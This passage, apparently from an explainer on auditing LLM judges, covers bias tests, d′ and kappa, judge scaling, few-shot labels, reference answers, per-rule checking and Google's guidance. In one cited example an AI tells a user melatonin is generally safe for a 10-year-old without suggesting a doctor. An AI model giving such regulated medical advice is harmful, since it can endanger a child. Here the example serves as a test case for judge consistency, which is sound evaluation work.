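In Soumik's study, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5%, each with a margin of error of about 5 points. The difference is too small to show which is better, so it doesn't support Soumik's conclusion that a cheaper model with the right strategy can outperform a frontier judge.

Higher agreement also doesn't prove that a judge has become less biased. A judge's tie counted as correct when the human label was a tie, so a strategy that produces more ties could raise agreement that way. Requiring step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o prefer longer answers, which it hadn't done before. After adding a debiasing prompt, a checker should repeat the bias tests as well as the accuracy test.

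### Helping a weak judge

**A better judge.** A stronger model can remedy weak discrimination, but a newer or larger one may not be better at the task. Yang, Hou and Yang made 18 comparisons across three datasets, each between a judge and the next one up in its family. Only two showed a significant gain after correction for multiple tests, both for the step from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B. Going from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters raised accuracy from 46.3% to 67.8% on LLMBar but changed it from 77.9% to 76.9% on PandaLM. Candidate judges should therefore be tested on the same labeled answers from the real task.

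**Labeled examples.** Laubrock put correctly labeled texts in the prompt before each text to be judged. With 16 examples, d′ rose reliably in 8 of 11 tests on chat messages and 4 of 6 on textbook summaries, while two examples barely helped. Some models still did worse than chance.

A simple classifier based on word frequencies had a d′ of 1.73 on the same chat messages, so the messages contained usable information that those models weren't using. With enough labels, a small classifier may therefore beat asking the model directly. But Laubrock also found that fine-tuning a model on about 2,000 labeled news texts improved its verdicts on newspaper articles and textbook summaries while reversing them on chats, so a trained judge needs testing on every kind of text it will judge.

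A correct reference answer lets the judge check answers against it, but it may also move the judge's threshold. Usami and colleagues had Qwen3.8 compare programs with and without a reference program in the prompt. On 32 pairs with one faulty program, each shown in both orders, the reference raised correct choices from 59 to 63 out of 64. But when both programs were correct, the number of correct ties fell from 64 to 55. A greater tendency to pick a winner could explain both changes, so this small test isn't good evidence of better discrimination.

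Asking a judge about one requirement at a time can change its verdict. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues) compares judges' verdicts on single rules with their verdicts on whole sets of rules. In one example, an AI told a user that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and didn't suggest seeing a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked the response against the rule on regulated advice alone, but found none when it checked the response against a long document that included that rule.

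Nearly all of these inconsistencies came from greater leniency with the larger set, and they became more common as the set grew. Prompting for structured reasoning didn't reliably help, but clearer rules and further training did.

Inconsistency doesn't show which verdict is right. Asking about each rule separately can also make a system too strict. If a judge wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time on each of 20 rules, and these errors are independent, a good answer has a 33% chance of failing at least one. Splitting a question this way therefore requires measuring H and F for the combined verdict as well as for each rule.

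### How Google's guidance compares

Google published advice on auditing judges in October 2026. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), Google recommends that teams check whether a judge scores the same output consistently, compare its verdicts with experts' using a measure that corrects for chance agreement, and use several judges. The last recommendation includes giving each criterion to a separate evaluator and comparing at least two models' assessments of the same output.

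The guidance is right that a lenient judge can look accurate when most of the test answers are good. But a chance-corrected measure such as Cohen's kappa still doesn't separate leniency from weak discrimination. When half of the answers are good, kappa equals J, so judge B's kappa is 0.40. A judge that passes 99.9% of good answers and 59.9% of bad ones has the same kappa, although its d′ is 2.8 and B's is 1.05. The lenient judge needs a higher threshold, while B needs to be replaced.

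Judge C would probably do well under this guidance. Its length bias doesn't make its scores vary between runs, and its kappa of 0.60 is not far below judge A's 0.68. A second judge that also prefers long answers would agree with it. Lagonsin reports that Google warns about length and position bias, but none of the guidance's three parts, as described, includes a swap test, a padding test or separate error rates for each slice.

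Yang, Hou and Yang propose a checklist that includes swap and padding tests, the number of readable verdicts, the rule for handling unreadable ones and, for a jury, the correlation between its members' errors. Adding H and F for each slice would let a reader tell judges A, B and C apart.
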